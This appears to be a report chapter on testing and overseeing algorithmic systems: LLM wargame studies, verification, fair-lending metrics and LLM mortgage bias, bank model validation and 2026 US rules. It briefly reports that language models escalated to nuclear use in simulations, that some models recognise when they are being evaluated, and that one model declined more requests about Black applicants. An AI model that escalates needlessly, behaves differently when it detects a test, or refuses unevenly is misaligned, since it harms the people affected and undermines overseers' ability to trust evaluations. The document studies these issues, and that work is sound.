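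Testers can report results separately for each condition, so that a commander can recalculate the miss rate when the mix of conditions changes. They can also hire people to try to fool the system. If a team finds four disguises that work in a week, then at least four exist, but there is no statistical bound on how many the team overlooked. A determined enemy would have more time to look for others and more to gain from finding them.

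### Language models in simulated crises

There is no set of past cases with agreed right answers for testing advice in a military crisis, so researchers test language models in wargames. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models studied escalated in ways difficult to predict. In rare cases the models used nuclear weapons.

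Later experiments have produced very different rates of nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

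GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only the scenarios without deadlines could have concluded that the model was cautious and approved it for use in a crisis with an ultimatum. Payne notes that the deadline scenarios also differed from the others in content, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

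The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the scoring.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis but let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to establish whether the goal or some other feature of the game made the difference.

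*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger experiment that tested models on single decisions. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the answers about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended either using them or threatening to use them 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

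This conflicts less with Payne's results than it appears to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference presumably comes from differences in the models and scoring, and from having an opponent that retaliates.

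Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. One sensible answer in a demonstration is therefore weak evidence. Consistency is not enough either, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

Small changes to the set-up can also make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted the 2024 wargame for a small model, Mistral-7B. An instruction of fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

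That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in ten runs, but that result is compatible with a nuclear-use rate of up to about 26%. And if a short instruction can more than halve the score, another might raise it, as League and Dawson's change of objective apparently did. Tests should therefore use the exact version that officers will use, with its instructions, documents and tools, and should be repeated when any of these change. Jensen and colleagues also recommend testing any system in use separately.

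A single simulated run in which a model recommends a needless strike proves that such a failure is possible. Simulations can also show which changes make failures more common. They cannot measure how often a model would fail in real crises, because nobody can draw a random sample of future crises, and experts often disagree about the right decision even in invented ones. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, therefore accepts wargames as stress tests but not as sufficient evidence that a model is safe to use for consequential decisions. Replacing the human opponent with another language model adds another difficulty. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that such agents are not human decision-makers and that their behaviour reflects their training and instructions.

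Some current models also show signs of recognising evaluations, which weakens any inference from their behaviour in a test to their behaviour in use.

### What a proof can add

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, so it does not rely on sampling. Suppose a tiny neural network scores loan applications using the applicant's income *x* and debt payments *y*, both in thousands of dollars. Its single hidden neuron outputs 2*x* − *y*, or zero if that is negative. The score is the neuron's output minus 3*y*, and applicants need at least 35 to pass.

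For applicants with an income between 40 and 42 and debt payments between 9 and 10, the neuron's output lies between 2 × 40 − 10 = 70 and 2 × 42 − 9 = 75. The network then subtracts between 27 and 30, so the score lies between 40 and 48. Every such applicant passes, including those with combinations of income and debt payments that nobody has tested.

Verification programs carry ranges through a larger network in much the same way, one layer at a time. The ranges tend to widen at each layer until they are too loose to prove anything. A program can tighten them by treating a neuron's zero and nonzero outputs as separate cases, but 50 neurons that could fall into either case allow more than a thousand trillion combinations. Much of the research aims to avoid checking most of these combinations. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) summarise the 2025 edition of an annual competition for such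 programs in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams entered tools, and the competition had 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones.

Researchers have proved useful properties of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Tools can also check much larger image classifiers when the property is narrow enough. A language model that advises a commander is far larger still, and it is hard even to define what to prove about it. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions in military use will lead to catastrophic escalation.

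A gatekeeper could reasonably demand a proof that a higher income never lowers the score in a small credit model, as with the simple scoring formula earlier, but the proof would not catch a wrong income figure.

For a vehicle classifier, a typical proof shows that the label stays the same if no pixel in a particular image changes by more than a small amount. If the original label is wrong, it stays wrong under all of those changes. Netting over a truck changes the pixels by much more than such a proof allows, and no formula describes every picture of a truck under a net.

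## Testing a lending system for discrimination

A credit model can be accurate overall and still lead a lender to reject creditworthy applicants in one group far more often than in another. To check for this, a reviewer has to know each applicant's group. American mortgage lenders record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. For most other consumer loans, the law bars lenders from collecting this information, so reviewers estimate it from names and addresses.

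### Three measures on one table

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant that a model predicts will default. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It includes how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender would not know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 120 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 60 | 120 |
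| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 80 |
| Approved, repaid | 840 | 680 |

The simplest measure is the approval ratio, which works like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits. In the table, the lender approves 76% of Group B and 88% of Group A, so the ratio is 0.86. Anyone with the approval records can calculate it, but a low ratio may reflect a real difference in risk.

Error rates account for who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers the model wrongly flags, which is 60 out of 900 (6.7%) in Group A and 120 out of 800 (15%) in Group B. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters the model misses, which is 40% in both groups.

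A calibrated model predicts risks that match the actual default rates in each group. If it gives 100 people in each group a 20% risk of default, about 20 in each group will default. For a simple yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged applicants who would default. Here the PPV is 50% in both groups.

The lender can therefore truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable for both groups. A refused applicant from Group B could still correctly object that good borrowers in her group are more than twice as likely to be turned away as good borrowers in Group A.

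### Why the measures conflict

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this disagreement follows from arithmetic whenever the groups default at different rates, even if the model is well built.

Let *p* be the share of a group's *N* applicants who would default. The model correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every defaulter it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV good borrowers. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged borrowers by all (1 − *p*)*N* good borrowers gives the false positive rate, FPR:

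FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different default rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged borrowers who default) and false negative rate (FNR, the share of defaulters the model misses), their false positive rates (the share of good borrowers flagged) must differ. The only exceptions are a model that never flags a good borrower and one that never catches a defaulter. For example, with a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4, a model catches 60% of defaulters and flags one good borrower for each defaulter it catches. In a group of 100 borrowers with a 10% default rate, it catches 6 defaulters and flags 6 of the 90 good borrowers, a false positive rate of 6.7%. With a 20% default rate, it catches 12 defaulters and flags 12 of the 80 good borrowers, a rate of 15%.

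The lender could lower Group B's false positive rate to 6.7% by flagging fewer of its members. If half of those flagged were still defaulters, the lender would catch only 53 of the group's 200 defaulters instead of 120. To keep catching 120, it would need 69% of the people it flagged in Group B to be defaulters, compared with 50% in Group A, so a flag would indicate a higher risk of default in Group B. The lender could also refuse more good borrowers in Group A until the false positive rates matched, but this would not help anyone in Group B.

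A reviewer can work out the drawbacks of each option, and a more accurate model could reduce the errors in both groups. But testing cannot determine whether equal error rates matter more than equal calibration. A good borrower would probably prefer equal error rates, while an investor in the loans would probably prefer equal calibration. As with any other error limit, the people who answer for the lender's decisions should choose between them before seeing which model does better by that measure.

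### A race-blind model that misjudged risk

Leaving race out of a model does not guarantee that it will estimate risk accurately for every group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans taken out through a large American online platform in 2019. They reasoned that if the platform priced risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The platform had apparently charged Black borrowers and men too little for their actual risk, and women too much.

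The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but using them in lending decisions would have been illegal. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for women by 1.5. The correction raised the model's AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a reviewer who checked only overall accuracy would probably have missed the errors.

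Comparing returns is useful because it needs only repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's group. But it covers only the loans the platform made, so a lender could turn away creditworthy Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans perfectly and still pass the test.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, and includes using race, or a variable that serves mainly as a stand-in for race, in a credit model. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it. Courts then ask whether the practice serves a legitimate business need and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need.

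Software has made the last question much easier to investigate. Analysts can fit hundreds of models to the same records, and models with nearly the same accuracy may reject different applicants. One might rely on how long applicants have lived at their address and another on whether they paid their rent on time. Analysts can vary the mix of variables, change the model's settings, or train a second model to detect gaps between groups and use its results to adjust the first to reduce them. They use race to compare or train the candidate models, but the finished model does not take race as an input.

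Chance limits what such a search can establish. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the approval ratio of 0.86 in the table has a 95% range of roughly 0.83 to 0.90. A lender that tries 200 candidate models and keeps the one with the best ratio has probably picked one whose ratio is partly due to chance, so it should repeat the comparison on fresh applicants. Even if the search finds no better model, one may exist among those the analysts did not try.

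An alternative model that approves more Black applicants might also approve fewer older ones or predict risk less accurately for women. A model that improves the approval ratio is usually slightly less accurate than the original, because the developers chose the original for its accuracy. In an unusually open review of a working credit model, the main dispute was how much accuracy a lender should give up.

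### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, the largely automated lending platform that Wang and colleagues studied, uses applicants' education as well as their finances to assess applications for personal loans. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that this could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with outside statisticians. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports.

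Before the testing began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' later income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the other colleges.

The monitor first looked for variables that acted as stand-ins for protected characteristics and found no sign of any for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was why they helped to predict repayment. The monitor tested variables one at a time, so it could not rule out stand-ins that arise when a machine-learning model combines variables internally. A combination could reveal race even if none of its variables did so alone.

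The monitor then compared outcomes and found that differences in interest rates fell below its threshold for concern, but Black applicants had a significantly lower approval rate. It searched for alternative models and found one that would probably have reduced the gap with an acceptable loss of accuracy. By then Upstart had replaced the model under review, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future versions instead of a particular model.

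Upstart accepted most of that procedure. It agreed to test every update and to search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter limit than the usual 0.80. But it rejected the monitor's standard for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the current model scores 0.700 for accuracy, with a plausible range of 0.690 to 0.710, and an alternative scores 0.696. Under the monitor's standard, the alternative is acceptable because its score falls within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly on the same applicants. This comparison is more precise because unusual applicants affect both scores in much the same way, and it might show that the alternative is less accurate by between 0.002 and 0.006. Upstart argued that accepting such models would unacceptably compromise accuracy, on which its lenders and investors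 depend.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference is real, but the monitor is right to ask whether such a small difference matters in practice. A range of uncertainty is an awkward way to answer that question. If the range reflects sampling error, it narrows as the test set grows, so a lender with more data would have to accept less loss of accuracy for no commercial reason. It seems preferable to fix a tolerance in advance, which the monitor says some lenders do. They might choose a 5% fall in performance, for example, because they already accept falls of that size before they rebuild a model. A lender that accepts such a fall to save work cannot easily object to the same fall when it would lead to more approvals for Black applicants.

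The monitor, Relman Colfax, warned that if an alternative must match the original exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing will be only for show. It conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart says its approach can reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Of the four conditions for an effective gatekeeper, Relman Colfax had competence, independence and, after cumbersome arrangements to protect confidential data, good access, but it lacked the authority to make Upstart adopt anything.

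### Language models and applicants' names

A language model that reads loan files may respond to an applicant's name even if it isn't told the applicant's race. Researchers can test for this more directly than they can with human underwriters, by sending the model the same application thousands of times and changing only the name.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications and gave each one three different credit scores. They submitted every version to GPT-4 Turbo twice, once labelling the applicant Black and once White. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the gaps grew to 13.3 and 0.47 points. On an average loan, that difference in rates would cost a low-scoring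 borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, apparently because the mention of race made it less likely to give a recommendation. A lender that relied on such a model might serve Black applicants more slowly even if the model's answers were fair.

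Lenders would not normally state an applicant's race, so the tests in which only a name suggested it are more realistic. In those tests, the racial gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations shrank to 1.3 percentage points for approvals and 0.10 percentage points for interest rates. They shrank again when the researchers gave the applicant's city instead of a name.

More recent models have done better in these tests. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) sent 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the applicant with the White name and 10 the applicant with the Black name. Two other open models also treated the groups alike. The paper is a preliminary draft and presents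 the authors' own views, not those of their employer, the Bank of England.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, medical triage and consumer credit. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference by race in any field. However, the lending test used only 12 basic credit files, and when the models ranked applicants side by side, it was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research.

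They also found that these models can detect when they are being tested. The models always ranked four identical applications under different names equally and, when asked, usually identified the request as a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, the models offered this explanation only about 2% of the time. A vendor's demonstration with identical files therefore proves little, and a gatekeeper should mix the pairs into a realistic batch. The gatekeeper should also vary the order of the files, because the models favoured whichever applicant came first at least as much as they favoured any racial group.

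Bias can also enter before the credit decision. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the work of a mortgage loan officer and found that non-English names systematically affected whether the models perceived an applicant as foreign. An assistant with this bias might ask a US citizen for immigration papers, causing a delay that would not show up in any approval ratio.

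Several remedies reduce these gaps. Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to obey fair lending law worked less well. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models given a fuller description of the application generally suggested rates that differed less by race. Toles and colleagues reduced bias with a method that adjusts a model's confidence in its answers.

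Removing the applicant's name before giving the file to the model is simpler and probably more dependable. When Bowen and colleagues withheld race, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates showed no racial gap among borrowers of similar risk. Removing names does not help with disparate impact, though, because a model that counts only half of seasonal workers' income will do so with or without their names.

Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma 3 still distinguished the two sets of names internally despite its good test results, and that strengthening this difference could reverse its decisions. Small changes to the model or its instructions could make its decisions biased, so a lender should repeat the paired test after each change.

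### How human underwriters compare

A fair test compares a language model with the people and software that lenders already use. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential data on mortgage applications. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and higher debts on average, and the race-blind automated underwriting systems approved them less often. Credit scores, debts and other recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and factors missing from the data probably explained some of it.

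GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap was several times larger than the unexplained gap in real lending, while its 1.3-point gap in the test with names was about the same size as the gap in real lending. The comparison is rough because Bowen and colleagues controlled everything except race, whereas Bhutta and colleagues had to adjust for differences between real applicants.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical White applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer, but paid almost the same for the loans they got. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost slightly larger. The smaller access gap may mean that software removed some human bias, but the lenders that adopted it may also have differed in other ways.

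### The federal rule of April 2026

Federal regulators have recently withdrawn much of the legal pressure to run such tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics, and for nearly 50 years the regulation implementing it also covered disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that ended this coverage from 21 July. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special programmes that lend to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed a broadly similar programme during its dispute with the monitor.

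The bureau's main argument, as KPMG (2026) summarises it, is that the act's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action. The bureau also pointed out, according to Winthrop & Weinstine, that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) traces the change to a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

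Opponents of the rule have brought at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts. A lawyer for the plaintiffs says the rule upends anti-discrimination law, and an advocate at the National Consumer Law Center argues that discrimination persists in disguised forms in financial products that use AI (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

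The outcome is hard to predict. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying partly on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable. The credit act has no such phrase, which helps the bureau, but the old regulation cited evidence from that act's legislative history that Congress had intended an effects test. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

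The 2015 decision still applies to mortgages, and the bureau cannot overturn it. A refused applicant or a housing group can sue a lender under the Fair Housing Act without showing that it intended to discriminate, although federal agencies are now less likely to help. The new rule therefore matters more for personal loans, car loans and credit cards, which the housing law generally does not cover. A lender such as Upstart has lost more of its legal reason to look for less discriminatory models than a mortgage lender has.

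States can also enforce their own laws. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The correction Coots and colleagues tried, adding race to the model, shows that this conflict can be real. The argument is weaker when a lender searches among models that never receive an applicant's race, though a court might still object to the lender choosing one of them for its racial results.

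Massachusetts used its consumer-protection law, among others, against the student lender Earnest Operations. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement over allegations that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Under the settlement, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its models and to test the models for unfair effects, with its own staff responsible for testing in the first instance.

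## Technical review inside banks and by their supervisors

Large American banks, like Earnest, rely first on their own staff to test their models. These model validators check that their colleagues' models are sound and fit for the stated use. Supervisors, the government agencies that examine banks, mostly look at how well the validators work and do not repeat the tests.

### How a bank validates a model

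From 2011 until April 2026, the main American description of this work was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Suppose a bank wants to use the model from the earlier example, which estimates income from bank statements and halves the income of seasonal workers. Suppose also that the developers caused this error by making the model count only half the pay from any job shorter than nine months, because they worried that such pay might stop.

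The bank first enters the model in its inventory. The Federal Reserve's cover letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for this list to include models in use, under development and recently retired. If a branch manager builds a scoring formula and never reports it, it will probably not reach a validator.

The validator then reviews the design, which bankers call checking its conceptual soundness. She reads the developers' documentation, which should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what it assumes. She would find the halving rule there but might not object, because the regulators recommended "informed conservatism", meaning adjustments that err on the side of caution when a model is uncertain. Counting doubtful income at half is cautious from the bank's point of view, since a fruit picker it refuses never appears in its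 records as a loss.

Next the validator compares the model's output with what happened. She could check the estimated incomes against tax returns, which would expose the error if she looked at seasonal workers separately. For a model that predicts defaults, she would wait for repayment records. Suppose it predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and the bank saw 260. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 230, so the model would seem to underestimate defaults. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so she would also have to judge how much of the excess was due to the economy. The Federal Reserve warned that validation is particularly important in good times, when estimates of risk tend to become too low and the data contain little evidence of how borrowers behave under stress.

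The bank can then approve the model, reject it or limit its use. It might allow the income model only for applicants with year-round jobs and send everyone else to an underwriter. That would protect the fruit picker much better than a paragraph about limitations, but only if the bank's software enforces it. Limits also address the use of a sound model for something it was not designed to do, which the regulators saw as the other main source of trouble besides errors in the model.

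After approval, staff monitor the model's performance, and under the 2011 guidance the bank reviewed each model at least once a year. Annual review suits a scorecard that stays the same for years, but it is too infrequent for software that changes as often as Desktop Underwriter, unless a new version also triggers a review.

### Effective challenge and the four conditions

The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. This is an early official description of a technical gatekeeper, and it covers three of the four conditions: independence (corresponding to incentives), competence, and authority (corresponding to influence).

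The list does not include access, although the documentation requirements provide much of it for models that a bank builds itself. The guidance applied equally to vendors' models, but a bank cannot document details that the vendor withholds.

The regulators wanted validators with technical knowledge and modelling skills. They also valued questions from the business managers who use a model, but were wary of relying on them, because these managers tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own results and rarely dispute an outcome in their favour. A head of lending with a sales target will complain about a model that refuses too many people but may say nothing about one that approves too many. This bias could help in the fruit picker's case, because a branch in a farming town that keeps losing good customers has a reason to complain.

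Validators were independent to a degree. They generally had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result, though developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically. But validators still work for the bank, and its executives decide their pay and promotion, so putting them in a separate department reduces the pressure on them but doesn't remove it.

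The regulators expected somebody in the bank to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They also recognised that formal authority is not enough, and that validators need stature in the organisation and the support of senior managers. A validator who has to ask executives for support each time she wants to stop one of their own projects will probably object to only some of them.

### The London Whale

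A year after the guidance appeared, a model that had passed internal review at JPMorgan Chase contributed to one of the best-known trading losses in banking. The bank's investment office in London traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies seem to repay their debts. Its positions were so large that the trader behind them became known as the London Whale. *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to regulators from Senator Carl Levin of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that the face value of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to about $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. By December the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion.

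The bank limited the office's risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day in ordinary markets, at a chosen level of confidence. If the 95% VaR is $100 million, the portfolio should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the office escaped this limit. The office breached it, the bank temporarily raised it, and the office then won approval for a new VaR model, which it used to take on more risk. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report, the new model cut the measured risk by half overnight. The bank did not lower the limit to match. If a model halves the measured risk of every position and the limit stays the same, traders can hold twice as much and still comply.

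The bank's own task force later found that the model underestimated the risk. Staff ran it by hand in spreadsheets, a process an internal review group had called "error prone", and the bank never automated it. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made market movements look half as large as they were. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%.

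The reviewers were competent enough to notice the weakness but did not stop the model. In the investment office itself, some risk managers told the task force that they did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

Another of the bank's models showed the danger in time for the bank to act. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at 99% confidence. In late February 2012, its estimate for the investment office rose to $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage". The head of the research group that had built the model defended it, pointing out that the office had added $33 billion of derivatives in those weeks. Levin argues in his letter that the bank could still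 have prevented the very large trades of late March, which made the losses much worse.

One year cannot confirm a figure that losses should exceed only once in 100 years, so Levin is too generous in treating the closeness of $6.3 billion and $6.2 billion as evidence that the model was accurate. Credit markets were also fairly calm in 2012, so a loss of that size might even suggest that the model underestimated the risk. The sudden fourfold increase was a good reason to investigate, whether or not the exact figure was right.

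The bank approved the model that halved the measured risk, while a risk manager dismissed the one that quadrupled it. Regulators had described this bias in 2011, and the Senate investigators recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers measured risk. Lenders could adopt a similar rule. If a new credit model approves far more applicants without predicting more defaults, a validator should find out why before the lender treats it as an improvement.

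Better validation might not have prevented the whole loss, because the traders also overstated the value of their positions. The bank later had to add $660 million to its reported first-quarter losses. The Senate investigators criticised the OCC, the bank's supervisor, for failing to discover the trades or investigate them properly, although they also accused the bank of keeping data from the OCC (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Investors may also have known too little. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* mentions concerns that the bank had not adequately disclosed its change of VaR model.

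JPMorgan suffered the loss itself and had a strong reason to find the cause, so its task force reported within a year. A credit model that wrongly refuses thousands of applicants causes the bank no comparable loss, so an equally basic spreadsheet error in it could go undetected for much longer.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, still describes validation before a model's first use as the general practice, and still covers vendors' models. But it applies to fewer banks and fewer systems, and puts less pressure on the banks it covers.

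| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those the agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Systems covered | Quantitative methods in general, including those that rely on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic, most fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI |
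| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Harm from models | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |

The agencies now say that failure to follow the guidance will not bring supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model must therefore show that this led to such a violation or practice before criticizing the bank.

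Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes a broader change in the same direction. The OCC and the FDIC have told examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on process and documentation. There is a good argument for this, since paperwork reveals little about whether a model works. However, a bank that wrongly refuses mortgages to fruit pickers takes no material financial risk, so examiners may miss the problem. The federal rule of the same month also gives them less reason to ask about disparate impact.

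The guidance probably does not cover fixed rules either. If the bank's software used a fixed rule, rather than a statistical model, to count only half of seasonal pay, the fruit picker would lose just as much.

The size threshold has a similar weakness. A bank with $20 billion in assets that put a quarter of them into home loans averaging $250,000 would have 20,000 mortgage borrowers. Its failure would threaten the financial system less than a giant bank's would, which justifies lighter supervision of its solvency. But a wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much at either bank. The agencies say the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if it relies heavily on complex models.

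The new text also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where validators sit in the organisation. JPMorgan's experience supports this, since its model went through a formal review. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of lending, while rigour is much harder to judge from outside. The agencies also accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished, though the people who call the need urgent are likely to be those who want to launch the model. In such cases, the agencies suggest closer monitoring or limits on the model's use.

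The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. Like the guidance, it explains that generative and agentic AI are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their own risk management to decide how to control these systems. The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit scorecard but not a language model that summarises the application for the underwriter.

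### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that gave its examiners a framework for the systems the April guidance had left out. The title is misleading, because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, which would include a chatbot that answers customers' questions about overdrafts.

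The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of super intelligence helps examiners decide what to ask. Its 16 components range from privacy and cybersecurity to testing and internal audit. The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026).

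The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend less on a system's technical sophistication than on the harm it could do, how much power the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The OCC points out that a simple program with permission to start payments could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a better test than the April guidance's emphasis on complexity, because it would direct an examiner to an agent that can send refusal letters by itself, however simple its rules.

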